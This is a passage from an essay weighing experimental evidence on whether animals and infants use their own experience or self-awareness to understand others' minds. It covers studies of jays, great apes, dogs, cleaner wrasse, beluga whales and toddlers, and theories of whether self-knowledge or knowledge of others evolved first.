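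This is fairly strong evidence against stress as the explanation for re-caching, though a study of eight birds could have missed a small effect. Thom and Clayton also didn't check whether the jays moved food around more during the original caching session, where the model's chain of events begins. The suggestion about trays doesn't depend on the rest of the model. Even if jays re-cache to protect their food, those that had stolen might do so because they know more about trays.

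### What a rival wants to eat

Other experiments tested whether jays respond to what an onlooker sees or wants. The onlooker's wants matter most here because Humphrey's story is about hunger. A jay that has eaten its fill of peanuts loses interest in them for a while but will still eat other food. *Current desires of conspecific observers affect cache-protection strategies* reported that California scrub jays and Eurasian jays hid relatively more of a food when the onlooker had just filled up on it and was therefore less likely to steal it.

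Amodio, Farrar and colleagues (2021), in *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches*, first tested whether Eurasian jays could combine information about what an onlooker wants and what it can see. They found no sign of this. They then tried to reproduce the original findings, but over five experiments they could not reproduce either effect. In a direct repeat of an experiment on what onlookers can see, the typical jay hid 50% of its food out of view when another jay was present and 44% when it was alone, a difference well within the range of chance.

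Most of the analyses included only seven birds, and many of these had taken part in the original studies about five years earlier. They may have changed with age or learned that nobody would steal from them. Amodio and colleagues also suspect that the original effects were overestimates, as would be expected if small studies are published mainly when they find an effect. Clayton, whose group did much of the original research, was also an author of this paper.

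These experiments used a different species from Emery and Clayton's and didn't test whether jays use their own experience. They still weaken confidence in the finding about thieves, because that finding came from similarly small groups.

### Infants with blindfolds

Psychologists have used blindfolds to run Heyes's test on human infants. Infants tend to look in the direction an adult's head turns. At 12 months they do this even if the adult is wearing a blindfold, but by 14 months they no longer follow a blindfolded adult.

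Meltzoff and Brooks, in *Self-Experience as a Mechanism for Learning About Others*, let 12-month-olds find out for themselves that a blindfold blocks the view. These infants then followed a blindfolded adult's gaze less than infants who had only handled the blindfold, or who had worn one with a window in it. The researchers also gave some 18-month-olds a trick blindfold that looked opaque but was see-through when worn. When an adult put one on and turned towards a toy, these infants followed her gaze more than infants who had worn a normal blindfold.

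The trick blindfold result is the more telling of the two. Infants of 18 months normally expect a blindfold to stop people from seeing, and they would have kept expecting this if they had relied on what they had observed of blindfolded people. A few minutes' experience of their own changed their minds. In an account from the University of Washington, the researchers describe the infants as betting that other people are like them, so that what they have found out for themselves holds for others too. Humphrey's introspectionist likewise bets that what is true of their own hunger is true of other people's.

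In *Do 18-Month-Olds Really Attribute Mental States to Others?*, Senju, Southgate and colleagues combined trick blindfolds with a test of false belief. Infants first wore either an opaque blindfold or a trick one. They then watched a puppet hide an object while an actor looked on. The actor put on a blindfold, and the puppet took the object away. Infants who had worn the opaque blindfold looked towards where the object had been, as if they expected the actor to search there, but those who had worn the trick blindfold did not. Neither group had seen anyone else wear such a blindfold before the test, so they could not have learned a rule about how people in blindfolds behave.

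### Apes and the tinsel barrier

Researchers have tried several versions of the goggles test on chimpanzees, with mixed results. Chimpanzees were no more likely to beg from a person in a see-through visor than from one in an opaque visor, and no more likely to follow the gaze of someone in a see-through mask than someone in an opaque one. But when they could steal a person's food from under either of two lids, they preferred the lid that the person couldn't see through. Both lids looked opaque from where the chimpanzees stood, so they had to remember what they had seen from the other side.

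In 2019, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues ran a larger test with 29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and four orangutans (*Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*). An experimenter showed each ape a frame covered in cloth and moved food and other objects behind it. For 23 apes the cloth was opaque. For the other 24 it was a mesh that looked the same from a distance but that they could see through up close.

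The next day the apes had a brief reminder and then all watched the same video:

1. A man in an ape costume, whom the researchers called Kong, hid an object in one of two boxes while an actor watched.
2. The actor went behind the tinsel barrier.
3. Kong moved the object to the other box, then took it out and left with it.
4. The actor came back and reached between the two boxes for six seconds, without favouring either.

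An ape that had found the barrier to be opaque should expect the actor to search the original box. But an ape that had seen through it should assume the actor saw the object being taken away, so it should have no reason to expect him to search either box.

An eye tracker recorded where the apes looked during the reach. The researchers gave each ape a score of (*T* − *D*)/(*T* + *D*), where *T* is the time it looked at the original box and *D* is the time it looked at the other one. An ape that looked at the original box for two seconds and the other for one would score 0.33, and an ape that looked at both for the same time would score 0.

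The apes that knew the barrier as opaque scored higher than the apes that had seen through it (P = 0.033). If the kind of barrier made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time. The opaque group looked at the original box significantly more than at the other, while the see-through group had no significant preference.

The result is less secure than it sounds. Seventeen of the 47 apes looked at neither box, so the comparison rests on 13 apes in the opaque group and 17 in the see-through group. The researchers also checked which box each ape looked at first, and found no difference between the groups (P = 0.46). With two measures, the chance that at least one crosses the usual 5% threshold by luck can be as high as 10%. Kano and colleagues reply that, in other studies, total looking time has given more consistent results than first looks, perhaps because it gives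 participants longer to form an expectation.

Kano and colleagues did rule out several alternative explanations that Heyes had raised for the infants' behaviour in Senju and colleagues' study. One was that infants with the trick blindfold might have been less distracted by the actor's blindfold, and so more likely to notice the puppet taking the object. The two groups of apes did not differ in how much attention they paid to the object's movements or to the barrier. Heyes had also wondered whether infants recognised the fabric from home, or picked up on differences in how the experimenter acted when showing the blindfolds. Kano and colleagues used cloth that the apes did not usually see, and had the same person handle both barriers in the same way.

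### How reliable are looking times?

The ape experiment and Senju and colleagues' infant study both use anticipatory looking, in which researchers use where an ape or infant looks before an event to infer what it expects. In an influential 2007 study, Victoria Southgate and others used this method to argue that two-year-olds understand false beliefs, but researchers have since had great difficulty repeating the finding.

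*The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* describes two experiments with children aged two to three that used the same sequence of events as the ape video. The children either showed no preference or looked more at the wrong place. *Is implicit Theory of Mind real but hard to detect?* reports that more realistic videos didn't help. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, by Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), followed the original materials as closely as possible, and the team included two of the original researchers. They tested 160 toddlers and found no evidence that the toddlers anticipated what the actor would do.

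The largest attempt so far used an easier test than one of false beliefs. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, tested whether people look in different places depending on whether an actor knows where something is. The 703 adults clearly did, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted difference. It remains unclear whether toddlers can't tell if the actor knows, or can tell but don't show it in where they look.

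None of these replications gave children an experience of their own to draw on, so they don't directly contradict the studies with trick blindfolds. Meltzoff and Brooks also used a different test, which measured whether infants followed someone's gaze. But the failed replications make it risky to rely on Senju and colleagues' result, which came from using the disputed method with infants of about the same age.

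Apes have done better than toddlers so far. *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016) had already found that apes look towards the place where an actor wrongly believes an object to be. Kano and colleagues found a similar preference in the opaque group, even after leaving out the three apes that had previously seen the same sequence of events. They suggest that toddlers may simply look at the last place where the object was, a habit that apes don't seem to share. This supports the idea that apes' looking times are informative. But the evolutionary argument depends on the difference between apes with different experiences, and that finding was new.

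Tomasello (2022), in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, is sceptical of looking tests for another reason. They don't require the animal to act on its supposed understanding. He writes that apes consistently fail when they have to act on someone's false belief, but he accepts that they know what others can see and have seen. The experiment in which chimpanzees stole food from under lids is useful here because it required them to act and concerned only what the other person could see.

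### When chimpanzees expect others to share their taste

An animal can also use its own preferences to predict what a rival will choose. Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2016), in *Differing views*, found what looks like a case of this while testing for a more sophisticated ability. They attached two bread sticks of equal length to a board between two chimpanzees. One stick stuck up further above the board, so it looked longer to the competitor on the far side. The competitor chose first, and the other chimpanzee then chose without knowing which stick was gone. If the second chimpanzee understood how the sticks looked from the far side, it should have avoided the one that looked longer to the competitor.

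The 16 chimpanzees chose that stick less often with a competitor than alone. But alone, they preferred it, even though they could see that both sticks were the same length. Perhaps it looked bigger to them too, or easier to grab. With a competitor, their choices were no different from chance. So they might have taken the competitor's point of view, or they might have assumed that the competitor liked the same stick they did.

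To find out, Karg and colleagues changed the board so that both sticks were at the same height on the chimpanzee's side, but one still looked longer to the competitor. They tested eleven other chimpanzees, who preferred neither stick when alone. With a competitor, unlike the first group, they did not avoid the stick that looked longer to the competitor. The researchers concluded that the first group had projected their own preference onto the competitor.

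Six-year-old children who first played the original game with a competitor did better. They chose the stick that looked shorter to the competitor 75% of the time, compared with 43%, which is close to chance, when they were alone. The children had no preference of their own to project, so they must have worked out how the sticks looked to someone else. Children who first played alone showed no such difference, possibly because they had lost interest or realised that they would get a stick whatever they chose.

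The chimpanzees' performance is one of the more encouraging results for the evolutionary argument, although it counts as a failure in research on perspective-taking. They seem to have used their own experience to predict another's behavior, as Humphrey's introspectionist does, and the competitor probably did want the stick they expected it to want. But the second experiment used different chimpanzees, and the new board may simply have made the task harder. Even in training, when one stick really was longer, the original chimpanzees had trouble acting on what they could have worked out. They chose the longer stick 91% of the time when alone, and still went to its place 60% of the time after the competitor had taken it.

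The experiment also points to a limit on projection. The chimpanzees could predict a competitor that shared their preference, but Karg and colleagues leave open whether they could predict one that didn't. Apes have other ways to find out what someone wants. Tomasello describes a study in which all four species of great ape used a person's facial expressions towards different objects to predict which one he would choose.

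### Dogs remember but don't transfer

Dogs make an interesting comparison because they are good at reading people. Lonardo and colleagues tested 92 pet dogs with two tunnels of different colours, one containing a transparent screen and the other an opaque one. The dogs could not see the screens from where they started each trial.

First they let 32 dogs explore the tunnels and tested what the dogs remembered. An experimenter sat out of sight on the other side and made chopping sounds with a knife and board. Twenty-three of the dogs went first to the tunnel with the transparent screen, the only one they could see her through. The dogs had learned which tunnel they could see through, and used this to satisfy their own curiosity.

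The experimenter then looked at a bucket through one tunnel or the other. The dogs tended to look where she was looking, but it made no significant difference whether she could see the bucket. In a second experiment, 60 other dogs could steal food from in front of either tunnel after the experimenter had forbidden it and hidden behind a curtain. They hesitated longer when she was in the room than when she had left, but they did not prefer the food that she couldn't see.

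Lonardo and colleagues acknowledge that the dogs may not have had much reason to care. The experimenter never stopped them from stealing during the test, and they could usually eat both pieces of food. In the bucket task, she had placed the buckets herself, so a dog might have assumed that she was drawing attention to something she knew about but couldn't see. The experiments still show that an animal can use what it has learned from its own experience to guide its own behaviour without necessarily applying it to someone else, whereas the evolutionary argument depends on animals doing both.

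### How far does the barrier answer the objection?

If we accept the ape results, the simplest kind of behaviour-reading can't explain them. Both groups of apes watched identical videos and had never seen anyone else use the barrier, so if they had relied on a rule such as "people search for things where they last saw them", they would all have had the same expectation.

Critics can still offer a more complicated rule. The philosopher Robert Lurz has argued that an animal might think about seeing in terms of an unobstructed line between someone's eyes and an object. An ape could learn from its own experience that the opaque cloth blocks such lines and the mesh doesn't. It could then apply what it already knows about how people behave when something blocks the line, without attributing an experience of seeing to anybody.

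Meltzoff and Brooks reply that even this would be more than learning a physical fact, because a cloth can block the view only if someone is looking. Kano and colleagues add that chimpanzees in another study gestured to people in mirrors, where a person can see something without a direct line of gaze to it. But they accept that their own experiment doesn't rule out Lurz's explanation.

So the barrier test is better evidence of where the apes' information came from than of what they concluded from it. They seem to have used their own experience to predict what someone else would do, but they may have been reasoning about lines of sight rather than minds.

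### Does the animal have to know that it had the experience?

Even if apes do use their experience of the barrier, they may not be aware of having had it. A monkey that has fallen through a rotten branch may expect a rival to fall through it too. It learned a fact about the branch from its own fall, and it can apply that fact to the rival without remembering the fall or knowing anything about its own mind. Similarly, an ape could learn that the cloth with the tinsel hides things.

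According to *Evidence against implicit belief processing in a blindfold task*, people who used their own experience to work out a blindfolded person's belief would have to recognise the blindfold, recall their own experience with it, transfer this to the other person, work out what she can see and then infer what she believes. The adults in that study showed no sign of doing all this spontaneously. The recall need not involve self-awareness, because remembering what they had learned about the blindfold would be enough, just as most people know that stoves are hot without recalling how they found out.

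Computer models support the same point. *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning* describes a robot-learning model of Meltzoff and Brooks's findings that includes a single variable, which is either 0 or 1. Such a variable could store what a robot has learned about blindfolds without recording that the robot itself learned it.

The scrub jays that kept track of which tray they had filled in front of an onlooker may have remembered a particular event. That is closer to awareness of their own past, but they could have remembered the tray and the other bird without remembering themselves. The chimpanzees that seemed to project their preference didn't need to know they had one, either. They could simply have seen one stick as better and expected it to be taken first.

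In all these cases, the animal can treat what it has learned as a fact about an outside object, such as the cloth, the tray or the stick, but it can't do this so easily with hunger. Suppose a hungry chimpanzee plays the bread-stick game against a competitor that has just filled up on bread. If the chimpanzee thinks of the better stick as simply attractive, it will expect the competitor to take it. To predict correctly, it has to register that the stick attracts it because it is hungry, and that the competitor is not. The experiments with well-fed onlookers came closest to testing this, because the jays had to predict a rival whose appetite differed from their own. But the jays in the original study may have been responding to how the onlooker behaved, since the effect also appeared when they hadn't seen what it had eaten. Amodio and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the effect.

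## Do animals that recognise themselves understand other minds better?

An ape can learn from its own experience that a cloth blocks the view without being aware of having had that experience. Another way to test the evolutionary argument is to find out which animals are self-aware and whether they understand others better. In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup published a test of whether chimpanzees recognise themselves in a mirror, and he later used it as the basis for a prediction. Gallup (1992), in *The Reflective Mind*, explains that an animal must be able to conceive of itself to recognise its reflection. An animal that can do this should also be able to use its knowledge of its own mental states to infer similar states in others. Self-recognition and the ability to infer mental states should therefore appear in the same species, and in children at about the same age.

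Gallup thought the early evidence supported him. Chimpanzees, which recognise themselves, could tell people who had witnessed an event from people who hadn't. Macaques, which don't recognise themselves, seemed to take no account of what people or other monkeys knew.

### How the mark test works

The textbook page *Are Animals Conscious* describes Gallup's procedure with chimpanzees:

1. A chimpanzee spends ten days with a full-length mirror. At first it threatens its reflection as if it were another chimpanzee, but the threats soon almost stop.
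2. The experimenter anaesthetises it and paints part of one eyebrow ridge with a red dye that has no smell and doesn't irritate the skin.
3. The chimpanzee wakes up and sees itself in the mirror.

The chimpanzees looked in the mirror more than 25 times as often as before. They touched the red spot, then smelled and examined their fingers.

An animal passes only if it reaches for the mark when a mirror is present and not otherwise. Many experimenters also apply an invisible "sham" mark to check that the animal isn't reacting to the feel of the mark. In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, de Waal (2019) says a valid test also requires that the animal has stopped treating its reflection as a companion or rival, and that nobody has trained it to respond.

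Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans have passed the mirror test. Researchers have also reported that gorillas, bottlenose dolphins, Asian elephants, Eurasian magpies and Indian house crows passed. Monkeys fail without special training, and so do keas, cockatoos, ravens and carrion crows. Some of the positive results are doubtful. *Mirror stimulation in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)* notes that later studies failed to reproduce positive results in birds. In Hakai Magazine's *Is This Fish Self-Aware?*, Gallup accepts the evidence only for chimpanzees, orangutans and humans.

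### The fish that scrapes its throat

The fish in that headline is the cleaner wrasse, which eats parasites off the skin of larger fish. *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications* (2019) was the first study to report that the species passes. It explains that the wrasse is a good candidate because it notices coloured spots on skin and has a reason to respond to them. A wrasse normally removes a parasite from another fish by biting it, so one that mistook its reflection for another fish should bite the mirror. Instead, wrasse with a mark on their throats scraped their throats on the bottom of the tank.

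In *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022) gave 14 more fish a brown mark that looked like a parasite. All 14 scraped their throats, but only when there was a mirror. None of the ten fish with blue or green marks did.

De Waal objected that many fish scrape themselves by reflex, and that the mark, which the researchers injected under the wrasse's skin, may have itched. A colourless mark caused no scraping, so an itch alone didn't explain the behaviour, but an itch combined with the sight of a spot might. Rhesus monkeys ignore a mark they can only see, yet they have used mirrors to groom around implants in their heads. Gallup suggested that the wrasse were signalling to what they thought was another fish, to get it to remove the apparent parasite.

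Experiments with photographs partly answer both objections. In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* (2023), all ten fish passed the mark test. *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* (Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary, 2025) reports that when the researchers then showed fish photographs, the fish attacked pictures of strangers but not of themselves. With composite pictures, whether they attacked depended only on the face. Unmarked fish also scraped their throats when they saw a photograph of themselves with a brown spot painted on the throat, but not when the photograph was of a stranger. These fish had no mark that could itch, and if they were scraping to signal about a parasite, they should have done so to the stranger too.

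In *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) marked nine wrasse that had never seen a mirror. Seven attacked their reflections at first, typically for about nine minutes. All nine then began leaning towards the mirror and watching it as they swam away, as if checking whether the reflection moved with them. Six scraped their throats within two hours, one after about half an hour. Some later dropped bits of shrimp beside the mirror and followed them as they sank.

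Sogawa and colleagues conclude that the fish had a sense of self before they saw a mirror, because ordinary learning by association would take longer. The speed is evidence against slow trial and error, but half an hour may be long enough for a fish to discover that the reflection moves whenever the fish does, which would require little prior sense of self. Tierwelt's *Putzerlippfisch erkennt sich im Spiegel* (30 November 2026) reports that it is still controversial whether the wrasse recognised themselves.

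The evidence is weaker for beluga whales, the newest species on the list. Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, analysed recordings from 2001 of four whales at the New York Aquarium. Only two took much interest in the mirror. Trainers marked these two with black lipstick and used clear gloss or water for the sham marks. Natasha, one of the two, passed one of the 13 tests that the researchers could analyse. With a mark behind her right ear, she turned that side towards the mirror for 85% of her time there, compared with 35% before. She never did this with a sham mark. Her daughter Maris failed all 15 of her tests. One pass in 28 tests could easily be luck, although both whales also behaved in ways that suggested self-recognition, such as blowing bubbles at the mirror and biting them.

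### Recognising a body or a mind?

Even if all these animals do recognise themselves, they may be recognising only their bodies. When a chimpanzee raises its arm, it feels the arm move and sees the reflection move at the same time. Psychologists call this kinaesthetic-visual matching. Once the chimpanzee has noticed enough of these matches, it can use the reflection to find places on its own body, including a red spot on its brow. The matching requires a model of one's own body, which large apes may have needed for climbing, but it doesn't require knowledge of one's own hunger or fear.

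The psychologist Alain Morin used this possibility to argue that mirror tests had not shown awareness of mental states in any animal, even chimpanzees. He distinguishes public self-awareness, which concerns visible things such as behaviour and appearance, from private self-awareness, which concerns emotions, sensations and goals. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary reply that a photograph doesn't move, so a wrasse that recognises its photograph must have a mental image of its face. They count this as private self-awareness. But a face is part of an animal's appearance, so awareness of it is public by Morin's definition. The photographs show that the fish don't rely only on matching movements, but not that they are aware of sensations such as hunger.

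Alex Jordan, who worked on the wrasse studies, is similarly cautious in Sierra Club's *“Self-Aware” Fish Raise Questions About Animal Cognition*. He thinks the fish at least understand what a mirror does. He also thinks chimpanzees may well be self-conscious, but that the mirror test can't establish it.

Monkeys can learn to pass the mirror test, which chimpanzees pass without training. Scientific American's *Monkeys Seem to Recognize Their Reflections* describes macaques that studied themselves in mirrors after training. De Waal explains that, over thousands of trials, the experimenters had shone an irritating laser on the monkeys' faces in front of a mirror and rewarded them with food. The monkeys then touched marks on themselves, but also on walls and on other monkeys. He finds this about as meaningful as teaching a monkey to type "to be or not to be". The experiment does show that an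 animal can pass the test by learning to link what it sees with what it feels, though chimpanzees might pass for a different reason.

### Why a self-aware animal might fail

An animal may also fail the mirror test even though it recognises itself. Gorillas failed many early tests, perhaps because they avoid looking each other in the face and so don't look closely at their reflections. Koko, a gorilla raised by humans, passed. Even in great apes, elephants and magpies, only about 30–40% of individuals pass, according to Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary, who think the others probably don't care about the mark. If researchers had tested wrasse with only blue and green marks, they would have concluded that the fish can't recognise themselves. Dogs show little interest in mirrors, but they sniff a sample of their own urine for longer when someone has added another smell to it.

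Some animals fail the mirror test even though they have a reason to care about the mark and can use mirrors. Marmosets love chocolate cream and can use a mirror to find hidden food, but when experimenters dabbed some of the cream on the marmosets' heads, the animals tried to eat it off the mirror.

De Waal thinks it is a mistake to treat self-awareness as a yes-or-no question. Capuchin monkeys fail the mark test, but they don't mistake their reflections for strangers. From the first exposure, females made eye contact with their reflections about 38 times as often as with an unfamiliar monkey. He proposes that self-awareness builds up in layers and that every animal has some. A monkey, for example, has to know whether it is too heavy for a branch and whether it is strong enough to win a fight.

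If de Waal is right, Gallup's prediction should be that animals with more self-awareness understand others better, whether or not they pass a particular test. But an animal could be good at knowing its own weight and poor at knowing its own fear. Understanding others may be just as varied. Newen (2026), in *Animal empathy reconsidered*, compares rodents, apes, dogs and their relatives, and the crow family, and finds that each has its own profile of empathic abilities. So an animal's knowledge of its own emotions could be related to its empathy even if mirror recognition isn't.

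### The prediction across species

Great apes fit the prediction better than other animals do. They recognise themselves, they know what others can see, and in tests that track where they look, they seem to anticipate what someone with a false belief will do.

Cleaner wrasse pass the mark test, but the evidence that they understand other minds is limited. One experiment found that they are sensitive to what a partner can and can't see. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary call this basic perspective-taking and do not credit the fish with a full theory of mind. They suggest that self-awareness is necessary for theory of mind but not sufficient. This claim is weaker than Gallup's and is consistent with a fish that recognises itself but can't read minds. The evolutionary argument is also consistent with such a fish, since self-knowledge might benefit only animals that can use it.

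An animal that reads minds without being self-aware would be a bigger problem. Ravens and rhesus monkeys are both candidates. In 2016 Thomas Bugnyar and colleagues reported that ravens which had learned to look through a peephole guarded their food more carefully when the peephole was open and a recording of another raven was playing. Jonathan Flombaum and Laurie Santos found in 2005 that rhesus monkeys prefer to steal grapes from a person who can't see the grapes. Behaviour-reading might explain the monkeys' choices, but it explains the ravens' behaviour less well because they had no other bird to watch.

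Neither case refutes the claim that self-awareness is necessary for understanding other minds, because ravens and monkeys may be self-aware and still fail the mark test. Macaques look into tubes more often when they don't know where the food is, so they seem to monitor their own knowledge. That ability is closer to what Humphrey's introspectionist needs than finding a spot of paint. But if we explain away every failed mark test this way, no animal could count against the prediction. The mark test probably measures the wrong kind of self-awareness to settle the question.

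The species that pass don't have an obvious way of life in common, either. Orangutans pass despite being fairly solitary, while macaques live in troops full of rivals and fail. Cleaner wrasse live in hierarchies and have up to 3,000 encounters a day with other fish. They prefer eating a client's protective mucus to eating its parasites, so they have to judge what each client will tolerate. That sounds like a life in which Humphrey would expect self-awareness to evolve, but many animals with complicated social lives have failed. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary conclude that neither ecology nor brain size explains the pattern, and propose that the common ancestor of bony fish, birds and mammals was already self-aware. If so, self-awareness alone can't explain why some of its descendants understand others much better than the rest.

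### The prediction in children

The best evidence for Gallup's view comes from toddlers. In a chapter of *Infant Development*, edited by Lamb and Keller (1991), the psychologist Doris Bischof-Köhler describes a study of 36 children aged 16 to 24 months. An experimenter secretly dabbed dark blue eye shadow on each child's cheek and then put the child in front of a mirror. Children passed if they found the spot on their own face or called the reflection by their own name.

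In a separate session, a friendly playmate brought a teddy bear whose arm came off, apparently by accident. The playmate sobbed quietly for two and a half minutes. Some children comforted her, tried to mend the bear or fetched their mothers. Others stared in confusion or went on playing. The people who ran the two tests didn't know each other's results.

| | Showed empathy | Did not |
|---|---|---|
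| Recognised themselves | 18 | 4 |
| Did not recognise themselves | 0 | 14 |

The correlation was 0.80, and it was still 0.68 after Bischof-Köhler controlled for age. Her explanation for the four exceptions is that a child may understand someone's distress but be too shy or too busy to help. She also points out that empathy isn't always kind, because an enemy's distress can give pleasure. An animal competing for food could use the same understanding against a rival.

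Other social abilities appear before or after mirror self-recognition, which children don't usually show until the second half of their second year. The 12-month-olds in Meltzoff and Brooks's experiment used their own experience of a blindfold to judge what an adult could see. Explicit understanding of false beliefs comes much later, at about four years according to *Testing the stability of theory of mind* (Poulin-Dubois, Azar and colleagues, 2020). Even that may be too early, since Pesch, Semenov and Carlson (2020) note in *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* that four- and five-year-olds fail some modified versions of the false-belief task.

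So children begin to recognise themselves in mirrors at about the same time as they begin empathic helping. This is several months after infants first show signs of using their own experience to interpret others, and roughly two years before children can explain a false belief. Gallup could say that children need self-awareness first and then take time to learn about beliefs. That is plausible, but he would have to give up the prediction that the abilities appear together. The timing is less of a problem for Humphrey's argument, because it depends mainly on wants and feelings, which children understand before beliefs.

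### What a correlation can prove about cause

Toddlers who recognise themselves might comfort a playmate because self-awareness helps them understand her, or because a third ability underlies both self-recognition and comforting. Bischof-Köhler herself thinks both depend on mental imagery, which develops in the second year. A child who can imagine things can connect the figure in the mirror with herself, and can also put herself in the playmate's place. Controlling for age doesn't rule this out, because some children develop imagery earlier than others.

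The influence could also run the other way, from social responsiveness to self-recognition. Kristen-Antonow, Sodian and colleagues followed children from nine months to four years in *A longitudinal study of the emerging self* (2015). Infants' responses at nine months to an adult's face going still predicted whether they recognised themselves in a mirror at 24 months. Social responsiveness came before self-recognition in this study, but it may not have caused it.

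Shared ancestry also weakens comparisons between species. Chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans probably inherited both self-recognition and an understanding of other minds from the same ancestor, so they are closer to one observation than four. A large brain might also have given that ancestor each ability independently. The evidence would be stronger if the two abilities had appeared together several times in distantly related lineages, so it matters a lot whether magpies, elephants and dolphins really pass the mirror test.

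To show that self-awareness causes better mindreading, researchers would have to change how self-aware animals are and see whether their mindreading changes too. The barrier experiments gave apes different experiences but didn't change how self-aware they were. Researchers could instead test whether macaques that have learned to use a mirror on themselves become better at judging what a rival wants or can see than monkeys given as much training on something else. If they don't, recognising one's own body isn't enough to improve mindreading. An improvement would support Gallup, provided it extended to situations in which the monkeys had never seen a mirror.

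## Which came first, knowing oneself or knowing others?

Training macaques to use mirrors could show whether self-awareness improves their understanding of others, but it couldn't show which ability evolved first. Humphrey and Gallup both put self-knowledge first. Humphrey's introspectionists know their own hunger before they recognise anyone else's, and Gallup's apes use knowledge of their own minds to infer what others know. Several philosophers and scientists have proposed the opposite order, in which animals first represented what others see and want, and only later applied this ability to themselves. A single mechanism may instead have produced both kinds of knowledge from the start.

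If understanding others came first, self-awareness can't explain how animals began to predict each other's minds, and may even be a by-product of that ability.

### Interpreting yourself as you would a stranger

Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, argues that we find out what we believe, want and intend by turning our mindreading on ourselves. We do this quickly and unconsciously, so it feels like looking inward. He accepts that we have direct access to what we perceive and imagine. We also have evidence about ourselves that others lack, such as bodily feelings and inner speech, but we still have to interpret it. On this view, the monkey under the fruit tree can feel its empty stomach, but it can recognise that it wants the fruit only by using the same ability it uses on its rivals.

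Part of the evidence is that people often confabulate, sincerely giving false explanations of their own behaviour. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. When he flashed the instruction "walk" to the right half of one patient's brain, the patient got up and, when asked why, talked about going to get a Coke. The left half, which controls speech, had not seen the instruction and had apparently made up a plausible reason. The patient didn't seem to notice any difference between this and ordinary self-knowledge. Such cases show that people sometimes interpret themselves without realising it, but healthy people might also have some direct access to their own minds.

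### From cheetahs to introspection

Carruthers thinks mindreading evolved for social purposes. Everett's *Other Minds and the Origins of Consciousness* (2014) traces it further back, to predators and prey. Everett uses "consciousness" for something close to self-consciousness, the ability to represent one's own representations as representations. A Mars rover can find its way with an internal map, but it isn't conscious in this sense because it can't register that the map is only how things seem to it.

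Everett's route goes like this:

1. Cheetahs and gazelles are in an arms race. Cheetahs get faster, and gazelles get faster and start to zigzag. A metre can decide which of them survives.
2. Both animals perceive the world and keep track of where the other is, but neither registers how things seem to itself or to the other.
3. A mutant cheetah begins to represent what the gazelle sees. As it creeps up, it watches the gazelle's eyes and works out whether the gazelle would notice if it came a metre closer. It catches more gazelles than other cheetahs do. A gazelle that can imagine what the cheetah sees gains a similar advantage.
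4. The ability to represent another animal's view brings with it the ability to represent one's own. Everett thinks this is essentially a by-product.
5. Social animals find more uses for it. A wolf closing in on an elk can combine its own view with those of its packmates and the elk. Parents can imagine how things seem to their children, and take better care of them.
6. Humans come to examine their own thoughts even when nobody else is involved.

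Everett calls this private introspection a "spandrel", a biologist's word for a by-product, and thinks it has no basic function of its own.

If knowing others came before knowing oneself, an arms race between species is a sensible place to start. A cheetah is not much like a gazelle, so its own hunger and fear would be a poor guide to what the gazelle will do. Self-knowledge is more useful for predicting rivals of the same species, as in Humphrey's setting.

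Two of the steps are weak, though. Everett concedes that an ordinary cheetah could do the third step crudely by instinct. If it freezes whenever the gazelle raises its head, it doesn't need to imagine what the gazelle sees, and he gives no evidence that real cheetahs do anything more.

Everett's best example also counts against calling self-knowledge a by-product. Two people look at the same object from different positions, and one sees a rectangle while the other sees a circle. Once they tell each other how it looks, they can work out that it is a cylinder. To do this, each has to treat what they see as one view of the object, or they would have nothing to compare. The comparison depends partly on knowing how things seem to oneself, so selection could favour that knowledge directly. His claim is more plausible if it is limited to the introspection we do alone.

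### Why self-knowledge is hard to evolve from nothing

In *I in an other's eye*, Dix (2017) questions whether knowing oneself came first. A complex trait has to evolve in small steps, each useful when it appears. Self-knowledge lets people write soliloquies and pass on a culture, but these benefits came far too late to explain how self-knowledge began. Dix also doubts that knowing oneself is easy, because experts interviewed by researchers have great trouble explaining how they think.

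He proposes a path that starts with knowing others. A hunter does better if he can predict how a bear that has seen him will react. He can then move slowly to avoid scaring it, or jump up to drive it towards a companion with a spear. The hunter needs some model of how bears respond, but he doesn't have to imagine being a bear.

Predicting another human is harder, because the other human is also predicting you. Dix imagines a man with a spear approaching a woman sitting beside a hand axe. She reaches for the axe. The man could raise his spear, but if he can think "it's just because she thinks I am aggressive", he can lower it and avoid a fight. He now has a model of himself as she sees him, including the intentions she thinks he has. He needs only a small further step to think about his own intentions directly, without considering her view. His model of himself becomes more useful as it begins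 to match what he feels, and each improvement makes the next one worthwhile.

Dix doesn't claim to prove that this happened, and he wants his account to be useful for designing robots even if it is wrong about human evolution. Its strength is that each step is useful, but the self-first account can also proceed by small, useful steps. An ape that checks a tube when it is unsure finds the food more often, without needing language, culture or a rival. Humphrey's first introspectionist would also have benefited at once, because its companions got hungry whether or not they were aware of it. Dix's objection is stronger against a fully formed "I" that appears suddenly than against an animal that gradually gets better at registering its own doubt or hunger.

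### Learning who you are from other people

Edwardes (2019), in *The Origins of Self*, gives other people an even larger role. He thinks awareness of others is old and present in all primates, and perhaps in other animals, but that only humans are self-aware. In his account, human ancestors first modelled other individuals and the relationships between them. They then began to share these models through language, and so heard what others thought of them. He thinks the self we are aware of is a model we build in response to these opinions. Of the seven kinds of self he distinguishes, only the "actual self" is not a model, and we have no conscious access to it.

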